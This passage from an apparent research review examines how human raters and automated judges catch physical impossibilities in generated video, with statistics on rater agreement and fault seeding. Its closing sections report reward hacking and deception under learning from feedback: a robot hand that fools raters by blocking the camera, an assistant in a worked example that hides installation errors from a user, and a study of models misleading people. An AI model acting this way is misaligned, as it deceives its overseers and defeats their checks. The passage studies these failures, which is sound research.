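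The strict rule makes sense for physics, because one impossible event makes a clip impossible. But it also lets false alarms accumulate. If the majority wrongly rejects a share f of the true statements, and its mistakes are independent, a sound clip with m statements fails with probability

1 − (1 − f)^m

With five statements and an f of 5 per cent, the panel would reject 23 per cent of sound clips. Of the three commercial models' clips that failed on physics, 28 per cent failed only one statement, so such clips would be worth checking again. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that yes-or-no answers lose information about how serious a fault is.

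### Training and choosing raters

Training usually consists of instructions, worked examples and feedback. For *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 annotators studied examples and rated 30 to 50 videos in each practice round. Reviewers later checked 10 to 20 per cent of the data, and annotators whose work was inconsistent had to revise it. This kind of review makes raters agree more, but it helps them catch more violations only if the reviewers are right. It is safer to give feedback on clips for which the correct answer is already established, and then test raters on different clips.

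Worked examples can also teach raters the wrong standard. One example in the guide by Pothiraj and colleagues is a video that was supposed to show a Newton's cradle, a row of hanging metal balls that knock against each other. The guide gives its physics 3 out of 5 because the scene is plausible apart from the balls' unnatural movement. A rater who learns from this example will give a middling score to a clip whose main event is wrong. That may suit an average quality score, but a panel looking for violations should fail such a clip.

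In the two most thorough checks in the literature, Cui and colleagues used research staff with audio-visual expertise, and Zhang and colleagues used trained science and engineering graduates for the second stage of *Physion-Eval*. Neither study gave ordinary raters the same procedure, so nobody can say how much the expertise added. Physics teachers judge rolling wheels no better than students do, so their knowledge may be more useful for writing checklists and calculating correct answers than for watching clips, and only ordinary raters can show what the public would notice.

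### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers often report how well raters agree as evidence that their ratings are reliable. The simplest measure is the share of items on which raters give the same answer, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Fleiss' kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is how often two raters agree on an item, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often raters use each answer. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

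In the study by Cui and colleagues, all three raters agreed on 77.1 per cent of the statements about visible physics. On the rest they split two to one, so only one of the three pairs agreed. P is therefore 0.771 + 0.229/3 = 0.847. Raters used the two answers almost equally often, so Pₑ is about 0.51 and κ is about 0.69.

*PHYPROBE* reports a much lower κ of 0.148 for four non-experts who judged 30 pairs of videos. For each pair, they saw the scores from two versions of an automated judge and chose the version that better reflected the difference in severity between the videos. Because 73 per cent of their answers favoured the same version, two raters would have agreed 61 per cent of the time by chance. The κ implies that they agreed about 67 per cent of the time. This is a reason for caution about asking non-experts to make fine judgements of severity, but it doesn't measure how well they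 agree on whether an event is possible.

The table compares this result with others. *MSBench* (2026) tests videos made up of several shots, and *UVE* (2025) tests whether AI models can judge generated video.

| Study | Raters per item | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 3 research staff | Yes-or-no statements about visible physics | κ = 0.69 |
| Pothiraj and colleagues | 3 students | Physics, scored from 1 to 5 | α = 0.54 |
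| *PHYPROBE* | 4 non-experts | Which of two faulty videos was worse | κ = 0.42 |
| *PHYPROBE* | 4 non-experts | Which scores better reflected severity | κ = 0.15 |
| *MSBench* | 3 annotators | Which of two videos they preferred | κ = 0.36 |
| *UVE* | 3 annotators and the original label | Which of two videos was better | κ = 0.80 |

The choice of items partly explains the highest figure. The researchers who first labelled the videos for *UVE* discarded every pair they were unsure about, and the agreement test used only the remaining pairs. A panel cannot discard difficult clips in its everyday work.

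When violations are rare, κ can be low even if raters agree on most clips. Suppose two raters check 100 clips and each flags five, with only one flagged by both. They agree on 92 clips, but the expected agreement by chance is 90.5, so κ is only 0.16. This makes it hard to compare κ between a set with many violations and a set with few.

Scores from 1 to 5 need other statistics. Pothiraj and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha (α), which also corrects for chance, and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which compares differences between videos with differences between raters. For physics, α was 0.543 and the ICC was 0.773, the lowest of the four kinds of score on both measures. By the usual labels, the first is "moderate" and the second "excellent". But α describes a single rater's scores here, while this version of the ICC describes the average of three raters. If r is the reliability of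 one rater, the reliability of an average of k raters is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With an r of 0.543 and three raters, R is 0.78, close to the reported ICC. Eight raters would raise R to about 0.90 without making any individual rater better. Pothiraj and colleagues also noticed that annotators disagreed more about videos that broke physical laws, the ones a panel most needs to judge correctly.

Some measures of agreement are even looser. *VideoScore2* reports how often all the annotators' scores fall within one point of each other. On a scale from 1 to 5, two people scoring at random would agree this closely 52 per cent of the time. *PHYPROBE* reports that annotators avoid the extreme scores, which would make such agreement by chance more common.

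Agreement statistics don't measure accuracy. Raters who pass every clip agree perfectly but miss every impossible event. Raters who share a false belief about physics can also agree and all be wrong.

### When more raters help

Adding raters can help a great deal if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each rater has a 60 per cent chance of noticing any given violation, regardless of what the others notice. A panel of nine that decides by majority needs at least five raters to flag the clip. The probability of this is

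Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k), for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from nine. The result is 73 per cent, and with 99 raters it would be about 98 per cent.

Now suppose that 60 per cent of violations are easy and the rest are hard. Nine in ten raters notice each easy violation, but only 15 per cent notice each hard one. The average rater still catches 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60 per cent. A majority of nine catches almost all of the easy violations but only about one in 180 of the hard ones, so its total is also about 60 per cent. Ninety-nine raters would do no better, because most raters miss the same hard violations.

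Agreement is higher in the panel with the blind spot. Two raters in the first panel give the same answer on 52 per cent of violations, the rate expected by chance. Two raters in the second agree on 79 per cent, which gives a κ of 0.56. Choosing the panel with higher agreement would therefore mean choosing the one whose majority catches fewer violations.

The number of votes needed to reject a clip matters as much as the number of raters. The next table shows how nine raters would perform if each had the hit rate (46 per cent) and false alarm rate (25 per cent) from the first shadow experiment and their errors were independent.

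| Votes needed to flag | Hit rate | False alarm rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | >99% | 92% | 0.07 |
| 3 of 9 | 86% | 40% | 0.46 |
| 4 of 9 | 66% | 17% | 0.50 |
| 5 of 9 (majority) | 40% | 5% | 0.35 |

Fewer than half of the raters notice a typical impossible shadow, so a majority vote would catch a smaller share of these shadows than one rater working alone. The vote would still improve J by removing most of the false alarms, but requiring four votes would be better.

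A low threshold also helps catch violations that only a few raters notice. If 15 per cent of raters notice a kind of violation, at least one person in a panel of nine will flag it 77 per cent of the time. However, if each rater wrongly flags 5 per cent of clips with no violation, the panel will flag 37 per cent of those clips. This could work as a first stage, followed by a slower check of every flagged clip. It does not help with violations that nobody notices.

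Raters who look for different things may share fewer blind spots. One could watch the solid objects, another the liquids and a third the shadows. But fewer people would then check each kind of event, so this arrangement needs testing too.

### Seeding faults by type

Seeded faults measure what agreement statistics cannot, because the person running the test knows the right answers. A test could follow these steps:

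1. List the types of violation that matter for the intended use, such as vanishing objects, impossible collisions, falls at the wrong speed, wrong spin, shrinking liquids and inconsistent shadows.
2. Make at least 59 different faults of each type, in a range of sizes. A simulator is best when the exact size matters.
3. Make a sound version of each clip with the same editing or rendering, so that raters cannot use technical traces as a clue. Never show one rater both versions.
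4. Mix the clips into ordinary work without marking them. Keep violations about as rare as they normally are, because people miss a smaller share when there are many.
5. Record each rating, then ask what was wrong and where. Count a hit only if the answer describes the seeded fault.
6. Apply the panel's usual voting rule, and calculate the hit rate and false alarm rate separately for each type.
7. Count how many raters caught each fault.
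8. Keep the seeded clips out of model rankings and training data, and replace them before raters start to recognise them.

The seventh step can reveal a shared blind spot. If nine raters each had a 60 per cent chance of catching any given fault, only about 2.5 per cent of faults would be caught by two or fewer raters. In the example with easy and hard violations, the figure is 34 per cent. An analyst can then look at what those faults have in common.

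The figure of 59 in the second step comes from a short calculation. If a panel misses a share m of a certain type of fault, the chance that it catches n different faults in a row is (1 − m)^n. For a miss rate of 5 per cent and 59 faults, this is 0.95^59, or 4.8 per cent. A panel that catches all 59 therefore has a miss rate below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A stricter target, or allowing for one miss, requires more faults:

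| Miss rate to rule out | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

This test is demanding. A panel that catches 90 per cent of faults has only a 0.2 per cent chance of catching 59 in a row, and even one that catches 99 per cent would fail 45 per cent of the time. Most panels of ordinary raters will miss some faults, and the test is then useful for estimating their hit rate. With 59 faults and a hit rate of 60 per cent, the margin of error is 12 to 13 percentage points either way.

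Each type of fault needs its own set of 59. If a test has ten faults of each of six types and the panel catches them all, the panel could still be missing up to 26 per cent of any one type. Six full sets would take 354 faults, and if only 5 per cent of clips contained a fault, raters would have to watch about 7,000 clips. Someone with a smaller budget could test fewer types or make faults more common, but making them more common would probably overstate the hit rate in everyday work.

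The faults must also differ from each other. Showing one vanishing cup to 59 people measures how noticeable that disappearance is, and using 59 nearly identical vanishing cups is little better.

### What seeding cannot reveal

A panel can pass all of these tests and still miss types of violation that nobody thought to include, because the statistical confidence applies only to faults like those in the test. Whoever writes the list of faults relies on the same kind of intuition as the raters. A designer who wrongly believes that a ball slows down when a slope becomes gentler will not include that error, and might even use a clip of it as an example of correct physics.

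The raters' own results cannot show how many violations they missed, because raters tend to miss the same ones. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many they catch again. Applying this method to the overlap between two raters would give too low a total. Suppose that two raters check 1,000 violations with the mixture of easy and hard ones described earlier. Each finds 600, and 495 of these are the same. The second rater has found 82.5 per cent of the first rater's discoveries, so the estimated total is 600/0.825, or about 727, which is 273 too low.

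It is more useful to examine a random sample of approved clips by a method that doesn't depend on anyone's impression. An analyst can draw lines through shadows, measure a falling object's position in successive frames, or compare the volume of a liquid before and after pouring. Any new type of violation found this way can be added to the list for seeding. Measurement is slow and works only if the clip shows enough to measure. Automated judges could search far more clips, but they will reveal blind spots only if they detect violations that people miss.

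## Automated judges as a replacement or an aid

An automated judge can score far more clips than a panel of people, so it could replace the panel or search for violations the panel missed. Some automated judges are general vision-language models that answer a question about a clip. Others are models trained on human ratings, and a few are programs that measure the motion in a clip and compare it with the laws of physics.

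### Asking a general model

Zhang and colleagues gave the clips from *Physion-Eval* to ten general models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and asked whether the behaviour in each looked physically realistic. Each model received a sample of frames and returned a label with a confidence from 0 to 100.

The models had low J scores, at best 0.191 on third-person clips and 0.098 on first-person ones, because they called nearly every clip realistic. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed more than 74 per cent of the third-person clips with clear glitches and more than 90 per cent of the first-person ones.

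Giving the models more frames or more reasoning barely helped. When the researchers raised Gemini's sampling rate from one frame per second to ten, its J on Kling's third-person clips fell from 0.137 to 0.081. GPT-5.2's J on the same clips stayed between 0.02 and 0.03 with 12, 24 or 48 frames. Extra reasoning changed J by 0.02 at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning works mainly on words, so it can't recover a detail that the visual part of the model never picked up.

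The models' explanations were often wrong too. Like people, models can label a clip correctly for the wrong reason. In one generated clip, a piece of ice sprays water without cause and then grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed both faults and reported a shadow defect that did not exist.

### Why similar models score so much better in pairs

The tests in *PHYPROBE* seem to contradict these results. In each test, a model had to choose the more physically consistent of two clips. The table shows the percentage of correct choices by Gemini 3.1 Pro and by the paper's own specially trained judge.

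| Pair | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real clip and implausible clip generated from its first frame | 95.2 | 98.0 |
| Plausible and implausible clips of unrelated scenes | 86.2 | 98.9 |
| Two generated clips from the same prompt | 70.5 | 66.1 |
| Two generated clips of unrelated scenes | 73.7 | 75.2 |

Part of the explanation is that a model can call every clip realistic when it sees them one at a time, but has to choose when it sees a pair. If Gemini 3.0 Pro caught 25.6 per cent of the faulty third-person clips, about the most that its reported misses allow, and also reached the best reported J of 0.191, its false alarm rate would be 6.5 per cent and its d′ about 0.86. A judge with that d′ should choose correctly in about 73 per cent of pairs. Forcing a choice therefore makes a weak judge look much better, but it isn't enough to explain an accuracy of 95 per cent on pairs.

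The wording of the question probably matters as well. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, asked a model about the same clips in three ways. They said nothing about where the clips came from, or said that a clip might be generated, or said that it was generated. The stronger the hint, the more impossible clips the model caught and the more possible clips it wrongly rejected. Much of the change was therefore a lower threshold for flagging, though the model's explanations also improved. The question in *Physion-Eval* gave no hint that a clip might be generated. The prompt for pairs in *PHYPROBE* calls both clips "generated", even when one is real, and lists violations to look for. (The paper gives this prompt for a smaller Gemini model, but presumably used it for Pro too.)

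A third factor is that a model can often pick the real clip because it looks real. In a forced choice, this cue can decide the answer. Gemini's accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when both clips came from the same prompt and neither was real. The cue was also present in *Physion-Eval*, but it helps little if the model labels nearly everything realistic.

Some of that fall comes instead from how the pairs were labelled. When both clips are generated, the "correct" answer is the one a human rater scored higher, even if the scores differ by only one point out of five. The trained judge's accuracy on pairs from the same prompt rose from 66 to 77 per cent when the researchers kept only pairs at least three points apart. Gemini's errors on pairs of generated clips therefore include close calls where another person might have chosen the same clip as Gemini.

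The tests also contain different kinds of faults. InternVL2.5 26B is an older open-weight model with no special training. On 500 single clips that Wang and colleagues collected, it caught 58.4 per cent of the implausible clips and accepted 92.8 per cent of the plausible ones. Its J of 0.51 is far higher than any of the newer models scored in *Physion-Eval*. The implausible clips included a dolphin hanging above the sea and a woman who jumps off a cliff and never comes down. In *Physion-Eval*, too, models did better on fast and forceful events than on gentle ones.

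Anyone using a general model to judge single clips should therefore tell it that the clips may be generated, then use seeded faults to measure both its hits and its false alarms. Accuracy in comparing pairs of clips is a poor substitute for this test. When Gemini 3.1 Pro scored clips one at a time from 1 to 5, its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.28 and 0.40 on two test sets.

### Training a judge on ratings

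*PHYPROBE* describes a judge that gives each clip a violation score from 0 (physically consistent) to 1 (severely impossible). Its developers used an existing video model of two billion parameters, without changing it, to turn frames into lists of numbers describing their content. For each number, they calculated the average, spread and maximum over 48 frames, then trained a small network of about a million parameters to turn the results into a score.

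Training minimises the sum of three penalties, or losses. The ranking loss applies Christiano and colleagues' preference formula to pairs of clips, with the violation score in place of the reward. If clip A scores 0.8 and clip B scores 0.3, the formula gives a 62 per cent probability that A is worse. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct order, so it is 0.47 if A is worse and 0.97 if B is.

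Ranking alone doesn't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every score would leave the order unchanged. The regression loss therefore pulls each score towards a human rating where one exists. It grows with the square of the error up to 0.5 and more slowly after that, so that a few odd ratings don't dominate. The anchoring loss is the squared distance from 0 for real clips and from 1 for clips chosen as clear failures. The total is

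L = ranking loss + 10 × regression loss + 100 × anchoring loss

The developers tested each part by removing it. Without the anchoring loss, scores ranged from −0.40 to 4.13, and accuracy on plausible and implausible clips of unrelated scenes fell from 98.9 to 68.7 per cent. But the correlation with human ratings rose on both test sets, from 0.29 to 0.36 and from 0.60 to 0.66. This may be because anchoring mostly teaches the judge to recognise generated footage. In one source of training pairs, the real clip always counts as better than a generated version of the same scene, even if the generated one breaks no physical law.

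The judge also agreed with people 72.7 per cent of the time on MonetBench, a test of general video preferences, ahead of two models built to predict such preferences. The overlap between broken physics and poor quality may explain this result, but it also means the judge could score well on physics by detecting poor quality.

The paper defines physical consistency by how plausible people find a clip, and acknowledges that the judge's score approximates how strongly a person would perceive a violation. In one set of training labels, a visible defect is rated as more serious if it is nearer the centre of the picture, which affects whether people notice it but has nothing to do with physics.

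The developers tried to allow for violations that people miss, citing the shadow experiments by Nightingale and colleagues among their reasons. They converted a human rating of 5 out of 5 to a violation score of 0 and a rating of 4 to a score of 0.5, leaving the scores in between for faults too subtle for people to report. The judge gives clips different scores in that range, but no human ratings exist to check them, and the developers call the interpretation of these scores unvalidated.

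### Noise disappears but shared errors remain

A simple model shows why better training on ratings can't remove a shared blind spot. Suppose that rater i gives clip v the rating

yᵢ(v) = t(v) + b(v) + eᵢ

where t is the correct rating, b is an error that raters share about that kind of event, and eᵢ is a random error that averages zero. A model that minimises squared error learns the average rating:

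f(v) = t(v) + b(v)

The random errors cancel out, but b remains. More raters and more clips only help the model learn b more precisely. Raters in Twardy and Bingham's experiment mostly approved a bouncing ball when gravity nearly tripled. A judge that learned their ratings perfectly would approve it too, and so would a majority vote.

The solution is to use labels that don't depend on anyone's perception, such as those from a simulator, and then to test the judge on the output of video models, where the errors may look different.

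Wang and colleagues built their own judge. They had a language model rewrite captions of real videos so that each described something impossible but left the rest of the scene unchanged. A video model then made a clip from each new caption, and the researchers trained a vision-language model on 2,588 pairs of real and impossible clips. The trained model answers yes or no and then explains its answer. In their test, it caught 75.6 per cent of the implausible clips and accepted 89.2 per cent of the plausible ones, a J of 0.65, compared with 0.44 before training.

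Taking the labels from captions instead of ratings did not remove every blind spot. The researchers kept a pair only if a vision-language model, told that the clip was generated, could recognise the violation, so any violation the model missed never reached the training data. All the impossible clips in training were generated and all the possible ones were real, so the judge could have learned to spot generated footage instead. The test offers some protection against this because its plausible half mixes real and generated clips, but Wang and colleagues don't give separate results for the two in their main comparison.

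### Measuring the motion

Software can measure a clip instead of judging how it looks. The Physics-IQ benchmark's software marks which parts of the picture move and compares them with the parts that move in the real film. This can reveal a ball that rolls to the wrong place, but probably not one that turns brown on the way.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *PVBench* by estimating physical quantities for each object. One program outlines the object in every frame, another follows points on it through three-dimensional space, and a third estimates distances in metres. The software then calculates speed, acceleration, momentum and energy from the object's positions. Of the benchmark's 25 physical categories, 17 rely only on these numbers. Four, including heat and changes of state, rely on a vision-language model's assessment, and the other four use both.

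For momentum, the prompt gives the ratio of the objects' masses, and the software compares the total momentum before and after a collision. Suppose a ball moving at 2 metres per second hits an identical one at rest, and both then move in the same direction, at 0.4 and 1.2 metres per second. Their speeds should add up to 2 but add up to only 1.6, so a fifth of the momentum is missing. The clip would still receive full marks, because the scoring allows an error of up to 30 per cent. Chen and colleagues set these limits by hand. Some leniency is sensible, since the estimates themselves contain errors.

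How large those errors are depends on the quantity. Acceleration over three successive positions y₀, y₁ and y₂, each separated by a time Δt, is

a = (y₂ − 2y₁ + y₀) / Δt²

If software calculates acceleration from an object's position in three consecutive frames at 24 frames per second, a one-centimetre error in the middle position changes the result by 11.5 metres per second squared, which is more than gravity. Over a half-second fall of 1.2 metres, the same error in the final position changes the estimate of gravity by less than 1 per cent. Acceleration is therefore easy to measure over a long, unobstructed fall but hard to measure during a brief contact. The estimate also depends on scale, so if the software treats a model cliff as full-sized, it will get gravity wrong for the same reason that a viewer would.

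Chen and colleagues compared measured scores with a vision-language model's scores on the same categories. The measured scores had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for the model's scores. The model gave full marks 73.7 per cent of the time, much as the models in *Physion-Eval* called nearly everything realistic.

The figure of 0.84, which Chen and colleagues present as evidence that the measurements are reliable, shows agreement with ten trained annotators, not with the truth. If the annotators all missed the same kind of error, a perfect instrument's scores would differ from theirs on exactly the clips where it was most useful. The researchers also chose some of the software's settings because they gave the highest correlation with human scores. They acknowledge that most categories lack a known right answer and plan to add simulated clips, which would be a better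 test.

Agreement also varied widely between categories:

| What the software assessed | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Energy conservation | 0.83 |
| Stability | 0.78 |
| Momentum conservation | 0.64 |
| Rate of spin | 0.44 |
| Direction of light and shadow | 0.27 |
| Object permanence | 0.13 |

Each figure comes from only 15 clips, so the true value for object permanence could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6. The low figure still makes sense, because software that loses track of a ball behind a box may record a disappearance that never happened, or mistake a different ball that comes out for the first one. The annotators for *IntPhys 2* caught nearly all vanishing objects, so people are probably the better judges of object permanence. The low correlation for light and shadow is harder to interpret, because people are poor at judging shadows and either the raters or the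 software could be wrong.

The spin scores are also hard to interpret. All 12 model configurations scored between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5, which could mean that every video model gets spin badly wrong or that the measurement fails on nearly every clip. People can't tell which by eye, because they accept almost any rate of spin. Testing the measurement on a few simulated wheels with a known rate of spin would settle the question.

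Measurement therefore avoids shared blind spots only where software can extract the relevant quantity accurately enough. Software can often do this for falls and simple collisions, but splashing milk, smoke and crowded scenes are much harder. An analyst who measures only what is easy will miss whatever goes wrong elsewhere in the clip.

### What the newest models still misread

The general models in these comparisons are older than the strongest ones of late 2026. Recent tests of newer models show what kinds of visual mistakes remain, though they don't cover finding physical violations in video. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related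 questions.

Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with older models. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a set of interactive visual puzzles, GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the picture caused 57.1 per cent of all failures, most often by mistaking depth. A physics judge must perceive depth correctly to tell whether a ball touched a wall or passed in front of it. The stronger model did better mainly because it misread the picture less often, so better models should make better physics judges, though they would still need testing on faulty clips.

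Using several models doesn't guarantee that one will catch what another misses. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models on 522 tasks that call for an intuitive understanding of a picture. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80 per cent of the failures had the same cause. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives a physical example, in which horses are pulling ploughs and the question is whether the chains are bearing the load. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that they hung slack. The example shows that a unanimous vote of three models from different companies can be wrong, but not how often this happens, because Elorian, a company that helped build the test, chose it to illustrate failure.

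### Combining people and models

An automated judge that is worse than a person can still be useful if it catches violations that people miss. *FlowBench* (2026), which tests questions about where objects are in a scene after something has moved, provides some evidence that people and models have different strengths. People correctly answered 87.2 per cent of questions about relative position but only 71.3 per cent of those that depended on a distance limit, such as how many objects were near another. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2 and 85.6 per cent, so its lead was about twice as large on the distance questions. But people and models answered different subsets of the questions and never worked together.

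The benefit of working together depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose that a viewer flags 35 per cent of faulty clips and 10 per cent of sound ones, while a model flags 26 and 6.5 per cent. These are close to the figures worked out above for third-person clips. If a clip fails when either of them flags it, and their answers are independent, then

H = 1 − (1 − 0.35)(1 − 0.26) = 0.52

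F = 1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.065) = 0.16

J rises from 0.25 for the viewer alone to 0.36 with the model added. Some of this gain comes from flagging more clips. The viewer alone could reach a hit rate of 46 per cent at the same false alarm rate by lowering the threshold, with no change in sensitivity. If the model catches only faults that the viewer already catches, the hit rate stays at 35 per cent while the false alarm rate still rises to 16 per cent. J then falls to 0.19, so adding the model would make the check worse.

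A team can find out which case applies by having the viewer and the model judge the same seeded faults independently, then counting how many of the viewer's misses the model caught for each type of fault. The results so far suggest some ways to divide the work that are worth trying. *PHYPROBE* reports that its judge can miss very brief events such as sudden disappearances, which people usually notice when they are watching the object. Software can check long falls and simple collisions, where people accept large errors. For shadows, an analyst with a ruler may still be more reliable than either the viewer or the model.

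## What happens when a system is trained on raters' approval

A rater who misses a fault while checking finished videos lets one bad clip through. If a developer then trains a model on the approved clips, that miss can affect every clip the model later makes. Training removes the faults that raters catch but tends to leave the ones they miss, so their approval becomes less useful for detecting the faults that remain.

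### Keeping only what raters approve

Suppose 60 per cent of a video model's clips have no faults. Another 30 per cent have a fault that is easy to see, such as a vanishing cup, and raters catch 90 per cent of these. The last 10 per cent have a fault that is hard to see, such as a wheel spinning at the wrong rate, and raters catch only 15 per cent of these. Raters also wrongly reject 10 per cent of the faultless clips. The developer keeps the approved clips, trains a new model that reproduces their mix of faultless and faulty clips, and then repeats the process once.

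In the first round, the share of clips that raters approve is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.655

Hard-to-see faults account for 0.085 of this, so they make up 0.085/0.655, or 13 per cent, of the new model's clips.

| | Original model | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound clips | 60.0% | 82.4% | 86.6% |
| Clips with an easy-to-see fault | 30.0% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Clips with a hard-to-see fault | 10.0% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
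| Clips that raters approve | 65.5% | 85.7% | 88.9% |
| Faulty clips that raters catch | 71% | 35% | 18% |

Training cut the share of faulty clips from 40 to 13 per cent, but 96 per cent of the remaining faults are of the kind that raters rarely notice. As a result, the raters' hit rate fell from 71 to 18 per cent and their J from 0.61 to 0.08, although the raters did not change. A developer who still relied on the hit rate measured before training would overestimate the current rate by a factor of about four. The panel therefore needs a new test after each round of training, with seeded faults like those the current model makes.

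More rounds would reduce the hard-to-see faults, but very slowly. If raters catch a share h of these faults and wrongly reject a share f of sound clips, each round multiplies the ratio of hard-to-see faults to sound clips by

(1 − h) / (1 − f) = 0.85/0.90 = 0.94

At that rate, the ratio of faulty to sound clips halves in about 12 rounds. If raters wrongly rejected 20 per cent of sound clips, the factor would be 1.06 and the ratio would rise every round. This happens whenever h is smaller than f, meaning J is negative for that kind of fault. A shared false belief can cause this. If 60 per cent of raters have the wrong idea about how balls move on ramps and always judge by it, each round multiplies the ratio of wrong to right motion in such clips by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

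The calculation assumes that each new model copies the approved mixture exactly and that raters catch the same share of each kind of fault every time. But real models also generalise from their training data. If both kinds of fault have a common cause, such as a poor representation of solid objects, then training against the visible ones could reduce the others too. Raters might also miss more of the easy faults once these become rare, or notice more of the subtle ones once obvious ones no longer distract them.

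### When a system finds what raters miss

Filtering only changes how often a model does things it already does. A system that adjusts its behaviour to win more approval can also develop new ways of getting it. It might shrink an error in motion until raters accept it.

Suppose a third of the easy-to-see faults become hard to see before the first round, so that each kind of fault appears in 20 per cent of the clips. After the same two rounds, 22.8 per cent of clips contain a hard-to-see fault, compared with 12.9 per cent under filtering alone. Raters approve 88.6 per cent of the clips, compared with 88.9 per cent under filtering alone, so the developer could not tell from the approval rate which of the two had happened.

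OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a short account of research by Christiano and colleagues on simulated robots and Atari games, describes a well-known early case. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the camera's position. Raters approved of clips that looked like grasping, and training made such clips more common, so the robot didn't need any intention to deceive.

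The evaluators misjudged depth in a scene where nothing physically impossible happened. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to estimate. That fix requires someone to notice the trick first, and the evaluators' approval would not have revealed it.

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to judge only events they saw in the clip, and allowed them to answer "can't tell". Rules like these discourage guessing, but they wouldn't help someone who wrongly believes they saw a robot pick something up.

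The researchers also report a failure with a different cause. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. A program made the comparisons in that test and always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so no human rater had made a mistake. The reward model had learned only part of the goal. Collecting new comparisons during training helps with this problem, but it would not have helped with the robot hand, because evaluators would have approved the new clips too.

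### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse the robot hand's kind of problem mathematically. A rater sees an observation O(s) of a full course of events s. Several courses of events may look the same, so the rater has a belief B about which of them took place. If G(s) is the true value of s, the rater judges it to be worth

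G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

where the sum covers every course of events s′ that the rater considers possible. With enough comparisons, a reward model learns G_obs, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. The system therefore learns to maximise how good events look to the rater.

The main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user, who sees only a log. If the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was hiding errors. If the installation fails with errors hidden, the log shows nothing, as if the assistant had never tried.

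An example with made-up values shows how this goes wrong. A successful installation is worth 6, doing nothing 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −5. Half of the attempts succeed. A trusting user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a failure was hidden, and so values the outcome at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the user |
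|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | (6 − 4)/2 = 1 | 1 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 | (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | −1 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but training on the user's judgements favours hiding them. This incentive would disappear if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 80 per cent, because an empty log would then look worse to the user than a visible error. When Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the example, the assistant switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

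The paper calls this failure *deceptive inflation*: the system's apparent value rises, and the rater overestimates it more. The opposite failure is *overjustification*, in which the system sacrifices real value to stop the rater from underestimating it. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

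Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best. The reason is simple. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the system, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

apparent value − true value = E⁺ − E⁻

Moving from the best behaviour to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true value. The left side of the equation, apparent value minus true value, therefore grows, so either E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The proof also covers direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

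One possible remedy is to account for the rater's limited view during training. In four tests with simulated raters, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs did so three times. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the failed test, the assistant kept hiding errors because the feedback contained too little information to determine how much the user minded them. The method also requires knowing what the rater believes, which was easy only because the raters were simulated.

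Some errors in generated video, such as tea that pours like water when the prompt asked for tea as thick as molasses, fit this analysis closely if the rater doesn't see the prompt. A shadow error that the rater misses is different, because it is visible on the screen. The same reasoning still applies if O(s) stands for what the rater notices, but the proof doesn't allow for the fact that a rater's attention can vary between viewings of the same clip.

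### Answers that became harder to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with real people. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard name for training with a reward model. People checked outputs that a language model had produced before and after this training, without being told which were which.

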